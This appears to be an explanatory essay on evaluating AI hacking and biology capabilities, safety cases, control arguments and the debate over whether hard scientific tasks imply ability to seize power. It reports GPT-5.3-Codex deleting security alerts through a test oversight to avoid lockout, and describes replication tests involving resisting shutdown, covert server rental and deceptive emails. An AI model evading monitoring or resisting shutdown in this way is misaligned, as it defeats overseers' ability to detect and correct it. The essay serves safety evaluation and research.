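A programmer asked to make a repair has usually been told which program to fix and what the problem is. An attacker has to choose a target from thousands of organisations without being told whether it has a usable flaw. She also has to stay unnoticed. A failed break-in can warn the victim, and a security team can disconnect a machine in the middle of an attack. A programmer whose repair fails loses some time but can keep studying the same fault.

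OpenAI found that past cyber incidents that caused severe harm had each required three skills. The attackers had to find advanced flaws that were useful in practice, carry out an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. Debugging is good practice for finding flaws, but it teaches little about avoiding detection.

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, has measured some of these skills separately. Its *Model Evaluation* describes GPT-5.3-Codex as strong on well-defined tasks, such as explaining a weakness, but weak at long-range planning, adapting to a scenario and evasion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for two later models. The table shows average success rates. The figures for the Codex models come from OpenAI's system card.

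| Model | Simulated network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion | Multi-stage scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 68% | 75% | 52% | not reported |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

Irregular tested the Codex models on a subset of its challenges and used more than one harness, so only the last two rows can be compared closely. Astra had a large lead over Sol in multi-stage scenarios but almost none in evasion. If a single ability determined the scores in all four columns, evasion should have improved as well. But the evasion challenges may have been a mixture of very easy and very hard ones, which would hide a moderate improvement. Astra solved 20 of the 22 shorter challenges at least once. The two it never solved must have been evasion challenges, since it had a perfect average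 in the other two groups.

One of OpenAI's scenarios locked out a model that set off too many alarms. GPT-5.3-Codex set them off but found an oversight in the test that let it delete the alerts and finish. After OpenAI fixed the oversight, the model kept trying similar things and failed. Its persistence and skill with computers helped somewhat against an active defence, but not enough to beat it.

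### Cyber and software trends

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber ability with time horizons, as METR does for software. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it is unclear whether these models mark a new, faster trend.

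AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results over the same period, using the same 80% success rate. Including Mythos Preview shortened it to 4 months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Software tasks, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
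| Software tasks, with Mythos Preview | 4 months | 8 times |

In the last three rows, the best models improved at both kinds of task at a similar pace. This would be expected if hacking ability came largely from coding ability. But, as with the common factor in benchmark scores, developers may instead have improved each ability separately. The two measurements also aren't fully independent, because METR's task set includes cybersecurity tasks.

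AISI fits its curve to the most capable models at each date, so the slopes for coding and hacking could be similar even if one company's model led in coding and another's led in hacking.

Similar slopes also don't mean similar levels of ability. Suppose models have a horizon of 16 hours for software and one hour for cyberattacks, and both horizons double every four months. The cyber horizon will always lag the software horizon by 16 months. Someone who knew only the slopes could not tell how long the lag was, or which ability was ahead.

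AISI also warns that its estimates are uncertain. Leaving out any one of the earlier models changes the February figure only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the test has just six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them on every attempt. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The test can therefore no longer measure how much better the newest models are.

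### The 32-step network attack

To test longer attacks, AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt and would probably have done better with a larger budget.

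Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The three successful attempts made up 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

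If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to finish 60% of the time. Evaluators who tested single steps might hardly notice the improvement.

The difference between three and six successes in ten could be luck. However, the later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which tests attacks on industrial equipment. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version got stuck in the part that involves ordinary office computing, so its failure revealed little about how well it could attack the equipment.

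Both simulations leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. AISI chooses the target, tells the model to attack it and starts it inside the network. The model faces no security team, none of the defensive software that companies often have, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

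Epoch AI mentions some sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, but its release led to no catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about ability, because safeguards, good defences or a lack of serious attempts would also explain it.

### Repairing software and attacking it

Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, but defenders need to find all of them. Suppose a program has five flaws and an agent has a 70% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The agent has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one, which may be enough for an attack, but only a 17% chance of finding all five. An agent that often fails to make programs safe could therefore still be good at breaking into them.

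*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested repair with 250 tasks based on real open-source programs to which the researchers had added flaws. Each AI agent received the code and a description of the threats to it, but not the type, location or number of the flaws. A repair passed only if it blocked the researchers' attacks and the program still worked normally. Repairs are harder to check than attacks because running an attack shows whether it works, while a repair that stops one attack may leave others open or disable the feature.

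Eleven agents each attempted every task four times. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average success rate, at 67.1%, followed by Muse Wonder at 66.1%, Gemini 4 Argon at 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 64.2%. In a Rasch model fitted to the results, the ranges of plausible ability for these four agents overlapped.

| Group in the Rasch analysis | Chance of success at the task of median difficulty |
|---|---|
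| The four leading agents | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.7 | 61% |
| The other five agents | 42% |

The analysis also identified 66 tasks at which even the strongest agent would fail more often than it succeeded.

CWE-bench doesn't test attacks, so it can't directly show whether agents would rank differently at attacking software than at repairing it. Astra's results suggest they might. It came fourth at repair, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* names attacking software as the area where the model clearly outperforms others.

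This comparison is uncertain for two reasons. Fewer than three percentage points separate the top four agents at repair, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted a task as failed if a safety filter refused it. OpenAI had warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work, so some of Astra's recorded failures may be repairs it was able to make.

The ranking of agents changes within repair. The researchers sorted the flaws into ten classes, and Astra and Opus 5.5 each had the best score outright in three. Astra completed 17 tasks that Opus 5.5 never did, while Opus 5.5 completed 33 that Astra never did.

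Astra was also more consistent than Opus 5.5. It succeeded on all four attempts at 138 tasks and had mixed results on 44, compared with 132 and 66 for Opus 5.5. Under the Rasch model, agents with nearly equal ability should have about the same number of mixed results, so one ability score doesn't fully describe these two. If the order of agents depends on the kind of flaw they have to repair, it would probably also change when they had to attack.

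### From High to Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI classifies its models under its *Preparedness Framework*. A model with a High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a Critical capability also needs them during development.

In cybersecurity, a High model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

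GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model met the standard for that rating, but could not rule it out because the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

GPT-5.2-Codex had missed the High level because it wasn't consistent enough. OpenAI measures consistency with a test of attacks on web applications, on which GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and the new model 90%. A change of category can therefore reflect a fairly small change in score. The new model failed all of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, and Irregular described the High rating as a conservative choice.

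On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites expert assessments and large advances in internal tests of both cybersecurity and agentic coding. OpenAI thus used ordinary programming results as part of its evidence for a possible dangerous capability.

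By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites three main pieces of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also discovered two unknown flaws. noze gives Astra's score on the new version as 39.0%.
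- In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

The gap between 100% and 39.0% shows how misleading the first score would have been on its own. The expert-led tests are the most relevant evidence because they involved the kind of target that the Critical definition describes. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that no earlier model had reached this level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeated the classification when the model came out on 3 September.

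Irregular also found a sharp improvement. In its FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Astra completed 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol completed 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI, because a model can meet the Critical definition by finding flaws in well-protected products, and attacking a well-defended organisation takes much more than a flaw in its browser.

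Irregular had also grouped the challenges by how difficult it predicted they would be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions were right about the Elite challenges, but both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. Sol did slightly worse on the Easy challenges than on the Medium or Hard ones. Even specialists in attacking software could only partly predict which real attacks would be difficult for an AI system.

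## Proxy tasks and the claim that a system cannot cause grave harm

High scores on programming and hacking tests can be a sign that a model is dangerous. A developer that wants to release a model often argues instead that it is too weak to cause grave harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an *inability argument*. The developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer published it and removed every restriction.

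The inability argument, which claims that a system cannot cause grave harm, is the most careful form of the reassuring inference. It is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and aircraft already use safety cases.

### The cyber template of 2024

In November 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It has five steps:

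1. Claim that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. Describe the attacks that could make this claim false, each with an attacker, a method and a target.
3. Choose proxy tasks that call for the skills each attack requires.
4. Set a threshold, the score at which the model would start to give an attacker real help.
5. Test the model with good elicitation and show that it stays below the threshold.

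In their example, the attacker has some technical background but no security training, and wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The model counts as safe if it can't raise this person's performance to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest attacks, meaning those that need the least skill. If a model can't help with these, they think it is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This assumes that attacks have the same order of difficulty for AI systems as for people, which may not be true. For example, a con artist may find it easier to trick a receptionist into revealing a password than to find an unknown software flaw, while a model may find the software flaw easier.

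Proxy tasks can't cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. For these, the template relies on the developer to watch for new attacks after release, revise the safety case and withdraw the model in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could happen faster than anyone could react, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download can't withdraw it at all.

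The threshold requires evidence about people as well as models. Evaluators need to know how a non-expert and an apprentice would score with only an internet search, but volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals would. The choice of tasks can also be biased, since a developer eager to release a model has a reason to pick tasks the model fails.

Developers can allow for some of these errors by leaving a margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the model on easier versions of the harmful task. If it can manage only a much simpler version, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that version and the harmful task. They give GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic, as an example of a model with a very comfortable margin.

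It is hard to know how large the margin should be for stronger models. GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose from 5% to 71% when researchers changed its harness. If the threshold had been 50%, the first score would have left a margin of 45 points, which would have been too small. Margins are also measured on a scale of difficulty, so they may mislead if that scale reflects what people find hard.

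An inability argument can fail at any step. If it depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. For 99.9% confidence in the whole argument, each claim would have to be about 99.99% certain. If any claim is false, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect safety, though a catastrophe won't necessarily follow. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work assign probabilities instead.

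### Necessary and sufficient proxies

An eyesight test is a good way to find people who shouldn't drive, because nobody can drive safely without seeing the road, but passing it doesn't show that someone can drive. Winning a car race does show that, but most good drivers have never won one, so an examiner learns almost nothing from the fact that someone hasn't won.

Failing a proxy task rules out the harmful feat only if the proxy is *necessary*, meaning that any system that can carry out the feat can also complete the proxy. For success to show that a system can carry out the feat, the proxies must together be *sufficient*, meaning that any system that can complete them all can also carry out the feat.

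| The proxies are | If the system fails one | If it completes them all |
|---|---|---|
| Each necessary, but not sufficient together | It can't carry out the feat | It may or may not be able to |
| Sufficient together, but not necessary | It may or may not be able to | It can carry out the feat |
| Both | It can't carry out the feat | It can carry out the feat |
| Neither | It may or may not be able to | It may or may not be able to |

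The first column of results also assumes that the failure was real, and that better elicitation would not have turned it into a success.

Goemans and colleagues accept a proxy task if it resembles a necessary step of the attack or if it predicts success well for some other reason. The first justification is stronger, because a necessary step remains necessary for any system that takes the same route, whereas a correlation may not hold for a system trained differently from those in the sample.

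An attacker may be able to skip a step that seems necessary. For example, many thieves break into networks with stolen passwords they have bought instead of finding an unknown flaw. A model that failed every test of finding flaws could still help such a thief search the network, pick out the valuable files and write the ransom note. To rule out this kind of harm, evaluators would have to show either that the victim's passwords were not for sale or that the model was no help with the rest of the attack.

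It is just as hard to show that success on proxy tasks is sufficient for the full feat, because a system may complete each part separately and still be unable to combine them. In Irregular's tests, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at most of the separate network attacks but at none of the multi-stage scenarios.

### Tests of autonomous replication

Autonomous replication is a harmful feat that involves no human attacker. A system outside human control would earn money, use it to buy computing power, install copies of itself and survive attempts to shut it down.

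An early proposal deliberately simplified the test of whether a system could make many copies of itself and resist shutdown. The system had to make only a few copies, and evaluators would assume it could make many more. It also needed only a plausible ability to resist shutdown. These simplifications make false alarms more likely and false reassurance less likely.

Almost any system capable of replication should pass the proposal's first group of tasks, which included opening an email account and a cloud computing account, installing a small language model on a rented server, and fixing a minor fault in a web-browsing tool. The evaluators would switch off the checks that websites use to block automated visitors, because the tasks were not meant to test whether a system could get past them.

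A system could replicate without these exact steps, for example by paying someone to install its copies. But a system that couldn't install a small model or fix a minor fault would be very unlikely to overcome all the larger problems that replication involves. Passing all the tasks would show little, since none required the system to earn money or deal with a serious obstacle.

A second group contained harder tasks that a capable system might fail. In one, the system had to build a client a working website that took bookings and payments, a job worth about $2,000. In another, it had to obtain a simulated student's password with a deceptive email, and in a third, it had to rent a new server without leaving a trail.

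None of these tasks is necessary for replication, because a system that is bad at building websites may be good at scams. But replication does require some way of earning money. If the tasks covered every practical way, failing all of them would rule out replication, even though failing any one would not. The proposal tried to include enough fairly easy ways of making money that a capable system would probably succeed at one or more.

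It also suggested that developers could keep every model below a set success rate, such as 50%, on tasks of this second kind. How much safety this gives depends on how close the tasks are to being necessary. Suppose there are ten tasks, and a system capable of replication has a 70% chance of completing each one, independently. It would complete fewer than five, and so pass as safe, about 5% of the time. If its chance on each task were 50%, it would pass as safe 38% of the time.

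Agents that now complete programming jobs lasting several hours could presumably do most of the tasks in the first group. Their developers can no longer rely on those tasks for reassurance, although completing them doesn't show that the agents could replicate themselves.

### The arithmetic of long feats

One reason that success at separate tasks may not be sufficient is that a harmful feat usually needs many steps to go right in the same attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is the product of their separate chances:

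*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

A system with a 90% chance of completing each of 20 steps has a 12% chance of completing them all. Raising the chance at each step to 95% increases the overall chance to 36%, and raising it to 99% increases the overall chance to 82%. An evaluator who tests only single steps will therefore tend to overestimate what a system can do.

If a system has a 5% chance of completing one necessary step, its chance of completing the whole feat can't exceed 5%, however good it is at the other steps. So one well-chosen proxy task can support an inability argument.

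A weak step no longer limits a system if a human partner can do that step. A system with a 99% chance of success at each of 19 steps and a 5% chance at the last has a 4% chance of completing the task alone, but a 74% chance with a partner who has a 90% chance of success at the last step.

Repeated attempts also raise the risk. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ

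Ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance of at least one success. A criminal can try the same attack on hundreds of companies, but someone who is arrested after the first attempt cannot try again. The same calculation applies to different routes to the same harm. If an attacker can try three independent routes with a 5% chance each, the total is 14%, and an evaluator who thought of only one route would wrongly put the risk at 5%.

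Real steps are rarely independent. Suppose half of all targets are weakly defended, and each of the 20 steps works 99% of the time against them and 81% of the time against the rest. The average success rate for a single step is still 90%, but 42% of attacks succeed instead of 12%, and nearly all the successful attacks are against the weak targets.

Retrying helps less when attempts aren't independent, as METR's repeated runs showed. If a method works on only one network in twenty, an attacker has to try it on ten different networks to have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

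### Virology questions and laboratory work

In biology, researchers have tested both what AI models know and whether that knowledge helps people do practical work. Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, and many include images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

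A high score on this test is neither necessary nor sufficient for laboratory work, so the result is less alarming than it first appears. The experts do such work for a living despite their lower scores, and o3 can't physically do it. The result does show that o3 can correctly answer questions that even specialists often get wrong, and those answers could be valuable to someone with less training.

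The virology test also shows why a threshold needs a human comparison. Clymer and colleagues gave a score above 50% on a set of relevant questions as an example of a proxy for help with biological weapons. They had a different and perhaps easier set in mind, but on the virology test a 50% threshold would have classed o3 as safe even though it outscored nearly all the experts.

Hong and colleagues tested the next step in the argument, whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In mid-2025 they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. They gave the novices a series of laboratory tasks that together modelled part of the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet group.

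*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends dividing the success rate of people with AI by the success rate of people without it. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. Here the ratio is about 0.8, but it is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction in success to nearly a threefold increase.

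A small trial can miss a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have failed to detect this roughly 70% of the time. It would almost certainly have detected a fivefold increase. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety, and calls for a 95% chance of detecting it. The trial meets that standard, but not a stricter one that treats a doubling as dangerous.

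For the same reason, the paper advises against concluding that a model is safe because a trial found "no significant difference". An ordinary test can return that result simply because the trial had too few participants. Researchers should instead decide beforehand how large an effect would worry them, then use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out an effect that large.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the separate tasks, which gave them more successes to analyse. They estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate suggests a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

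Even a modest benefit on each task could matter in a feat that requires several. If three independent tasks each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become 2.7 times as likely. The same calculation with the ends of the interval gives 0.4 times and 18 times. The completion rates in the trial showed no sign of such a gain, though nine successes are too few to rule out a moderate one.

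The trial is good evidence against the inference that a model able to outscore virologists on written questions must make novices several times better at laboratory work. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who might know which of a model's suggestions to trust and already have the manual skills that novices lack. It also can't show what later models would do, since they may give clearer instructions or notice mistakes in a photograph that a model from mid-2025 would miss.

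Laboratory trials take months, so developers will often have a newer model by the time the results appear. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes fitting a formula that uses a model's benchmark scores to predict how much it benefits users, then running new trials only as spot checks or when the formula predicts danger. Fitting the formula would require results from many trials with models of different strengths.

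### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to connect benchmark scores to harm without waiting for such trials. Its method replaces the yes-or-no threshold with an estimate of how much damage AI would add. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does.

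Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI increased each of these four quantities by half, the damage would rise to about $51 million, although no single change looks dramatic. A test of whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would measure only one of these four increases.

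To connect these quantities to AI, experts suppose that a given benchmark task is the hardest a model can solve, then estimate how likely a criminal group using that model would be to succeed at a given step. "Hardest" means that the model solves this task more than nine times in ten, solves easier ones too, and usually fails at anything harder. The method therefore assumes that the tasks form something close to a Guttman scale.

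*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from simple email fraud to espionage by a leading state. It used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench records each task's *first-solve time*, the time the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards, but it has no reliable measure of difficulty.

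They therefore had a language model rank 47 BountyBench tasks in four ways. It scored each task's difficulty, estimated how long each would take a person, repeatedly picked the easiest remaining task, and, in a separate ranking, repeatedly picked the hardest. They combined the four rankings with the Borda count, a voting method that gives each task points for its position in each ranking and adds them up. If higher numbers mean harder tasks, a task in positions 10, 12, 8 and 14 gets 44 points and ranks as harder than one with 40.

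The researchers also compared the result with a human expert's ranking of some of the tasks. Agreement between an AI judge and a human expert shows that they have similar ideas about what is difficult, but not that AI agents will fail at the tasks both consider hard. Irregular's specialists were only partly right when they predicted this for real attacks.

Murray and colleagues warn that the difficulty order is unreliable even for Cybench, where it is based on how long people took. A model that solves a task with a first-solve time of 40 minutes won't necessarily solve every task that people solved faster. Some tasks take a long time because they are tedious, and a first-solve time depends partly on luck because it records only the fastest team.

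Real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the researchers needed a way to place them on the scale. For BountyBench, they add up the positions of the tasks a model has solved, then find the longest run of tasks, starting from task 1, whose positions add up to no more than that total. For example, a model that solves tasks 2, 5, 9 and 14 has a total of 30. The first seven positions add up to 28 and the first eight to 36, so the model counts as able to solve tasks 1 to 7.

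This model failed five of those seven tasks and solved two harder ones. A model that solved only task 30 would receive the same level. The two models might be useful to very different attackers, but their estimated risk would be the same.

Estimating the effect of each level is also difficult. Nine cybersecurity experts did so for one kind of attack, ransomware against small companies. Each had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of ability, then revise these 50 estimates after a discussion. For the other eight attacks, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts.

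For the ransomware attack, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and their estimates of total damage were sometimes less than a tenth of the human experts'. They also sometimes said that a model able to solve a harder task would add less risk than one able to solve only an easier task. The method assumes the stronger model can do everything the weaker one can, so it should add at least as much risk. One explanation the researchers consider is that the simulated experts' judgment of the tasks' difficulty was more accurate than the official ranking.

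The estimated risk rose in seven of the nine cases when attackers had the best AI available in late 2025. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. For example, they had no suitable benchmark for tricking people, so they inferred a model's effect on email fraud from its skill at technical puzzles. The main benefit so far is that someone who disagrees with an estimate can see which number to dispute.

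### Arguments after a threshold

SaferAI's estimates assume that attackers can use everything a model can do. Developers increasingly rely on preventing this, because it becomes harder to argue that a model can't cause grave harm as models improve. Clymer and colleagues already expected this difficulty in 2024, when they thought a system able to automate half of all intellectual work could probably also earn money and copy itself on the internet, so its developer could no longer claim it was too weak to be dangerous.

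They predicted that developers would turn next to *control arguments*, which claim that a system can't cause a catastrophe because of the safeguards around it. Developers would then turn to arguments about the system's propensity, which claim that it would not attempt harm. Eventually people might have to rely on the judgement of other AI systems that they had found trustworthy.

Developers have made the first of these moves in two situations. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against its use for biological weapons because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous, though it had not established that it was. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex similarly for cyberattacks. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet its Critical definition, so the safety of that release depends on the model's safeguards and on who can use its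 full hacking abilities.

A control argument has the same steps as an inability argument, but the proxy tasks test whether a user or the system itself could get past the safeguards. The arithmetic of repeated attempts applies here too, because an attacker can try many ways of getting past a filter. Developers can detect and block some of these attempts, but not if the attacker has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The attacker could then run the model without its safeguards, and the risk would again depend on what the model is able to do. Clymer and colleagues therefore make the security of the weights a condition of every control argument.

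## Whether some tasks are so hard that only a dangerous system could do them

A developer that can no longer call its system too weak to cause grave harm might still hope to give it only useful work, such as finding a cure for a disease. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, is the best-known critic of this hope. His argument has three steps:

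1. Some valuable tasks are so hard that only a system that is good at planning in general can do them.
2. A system that is good at planning in general can also find plans that harm people, including plans to take power from them.
3. The first system able to do such a task is therefore already dangerous.

The valuable task would be a sufficient proxy task, since any system that completed it would also have a dangerous capability. Yudkowsky needs to show only that the same skill is enough both to cure a disease and to seize power, not that seizing power is easier.

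Chess shows why the argument applies to some tasks and not others. A chess program is safe because it searches only through legal moves. A person who had to win at chess by any means would probably buy a chess program. To beat the best program in the world, she might raise money and hire engineers. A general planner would have the same options. It would also find that money and influence help with almost any task.

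MIRI argues that an AI system that doesn't ultimately care about human welfare would probably want to disempower people if it had the chance. Training might prevent it from trying, but the argument here is about whether it could succeed.

### Large scientific projects

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett apply the argument to science in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024). They call a task hard only if very few possible courses of action succeed, people can describe the result they want but not the steps to it, and the work involves many kinds of obstacle that the system hasn't met before. Curing cancer and the Manhattan Project both count as hard in this sense. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand does not, because anyone can write down the steps.

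A system can't prepare in advance for all the obstacles in such a project. If each of ten stages could present any of 20 obstacles, and the right response depended on everything that had happened before, there would be about 10 trillion sequences to prepare for. It takes much less work to choose a response to each obstacle as it appears, based on the desired result. Gillen and Barnett conclude that a system able to do hard science must be roughly "consequentialist", meaning that it chooses actions for the results they bring. It needn't plan perfectly or pursue the result regardless of other consequences.

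MIRI's *The Problem* similarly claims that solving problems over a long time is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. If a system's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person who gets in the way is an obstacle in the same sense that a wall is.

People could keep a research system under control by deciding what it should learn and try next, but Gillen and Barnett think this would make it too slow. If people do a share *h* of the work at their old pace, the project can't go more than 1/*h* times as fast. Gillen and Barnett discuss AI that speeds up safety research 30 times, which would leave people at most about 3% of the work. For a threefold speedup, people could keep at most a third. The argument is therefore much stronger for a developer that wants decades of progress in a year than for one that wants a good research assistant.

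Gillen and Barnett expect escaping human control to be extremely difficult, but not clearly harder than the science, because both require skills such as working out how a complicated system behaves from limited, indirect evidence.

The least certain part of the argument is the claim that some tasks are so hard that only a dangerous system could do them. Cancer researchers don't face an opponent who learns their plans and tries to stop them. Success in science also doesn't seem to bring much skill in power struggles. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, but he lost his security clearance in 1954 after political opponents turned against him.

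### Comparative advantage

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, debated these questions with Yudkowsky in 2021. The reply associated with him is that the first system to do great science may be far worse at seizing power than at science.

In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo calls a single scale of intelligence a good first approximation and compares it to size. A machine can be bigger than a person even though height, width and weight are different things. His reply to Yudkowsky depends on intelligence also having different dimensions, since an AI may be very strong in one and weak in another.

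The reply uses the economic idea of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still has a comparative advantage in surgery, because her lead there is much larger. Similarly, an AI system might be far better than people at science but only slightly better at gaining power, or worse at it.

Suppose a scientific project requires a science ability of 30, a takeover requires a takeover ability of 20, and both abilities grow at the same rate as AI improves.

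| Science ability divided by takeover ability | Takeover ability when the system can first do the project | Further doublings until it could take over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | none, it already can |
| 1.5 | 20 | none, it has just become able to |
| 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 3 |

Yudkowsky's conclusion holds in the first two rows and fails in the others. But if abilities doubled every year, even a system with 12 times as much science ability would give people only three years. Ngo accepts that systems will eventually be able to take over easily, even if taking over isn't what they are best at. He hopes the first systems able to do some crucial work, such as making later systems safe, will come before then.

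One reason to expect such a gap is that evolution selected people strongly for pursuing goals in the world. So AI could probably beat people at many intellectual tasks while being much less driven to pursue goals of its own.

One counterargument is that physics, chemistry, biology and economics all took their modern form within a few centuries, though human brains had not evolved a separate part for each. An AI method that produced a capable astrophysicist would therefore probably produce a capable biochemist too. This argument gives less reason to expect skill at politics, since Barak and Edelman's figures on Swedish leaders suggest that scientific and political ability only partly go together even in people.

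A science system that couldn't seize power might still be unsafe. Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that the main danger is the power such systems would give whoever has them, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies. Someone could use a system's discovery to build a weapon even if the system couldn't plan a takeover.

### Animals and the Riemann hypothesis

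A thought experiment in support of Ngo's reply imagines someone watching evolution from outside and asking whether the first animals to take over the world will already have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann published this conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed in 1859. Humans took over the world long before then, because human intelligence, though general, is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics.

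One objection is that humans may not have been interested in proving the hypothesis. The order in which a species achieves things depends on what it tries to do, just as the order in which machines mastered games depended on what people worked on. It would be fairer to imagine many histories in which proving the hypothesis was humanity's main goal and many in which taking over the world was, and then compare the average time each took. If the proof took longer, it would be the harder task for humans.

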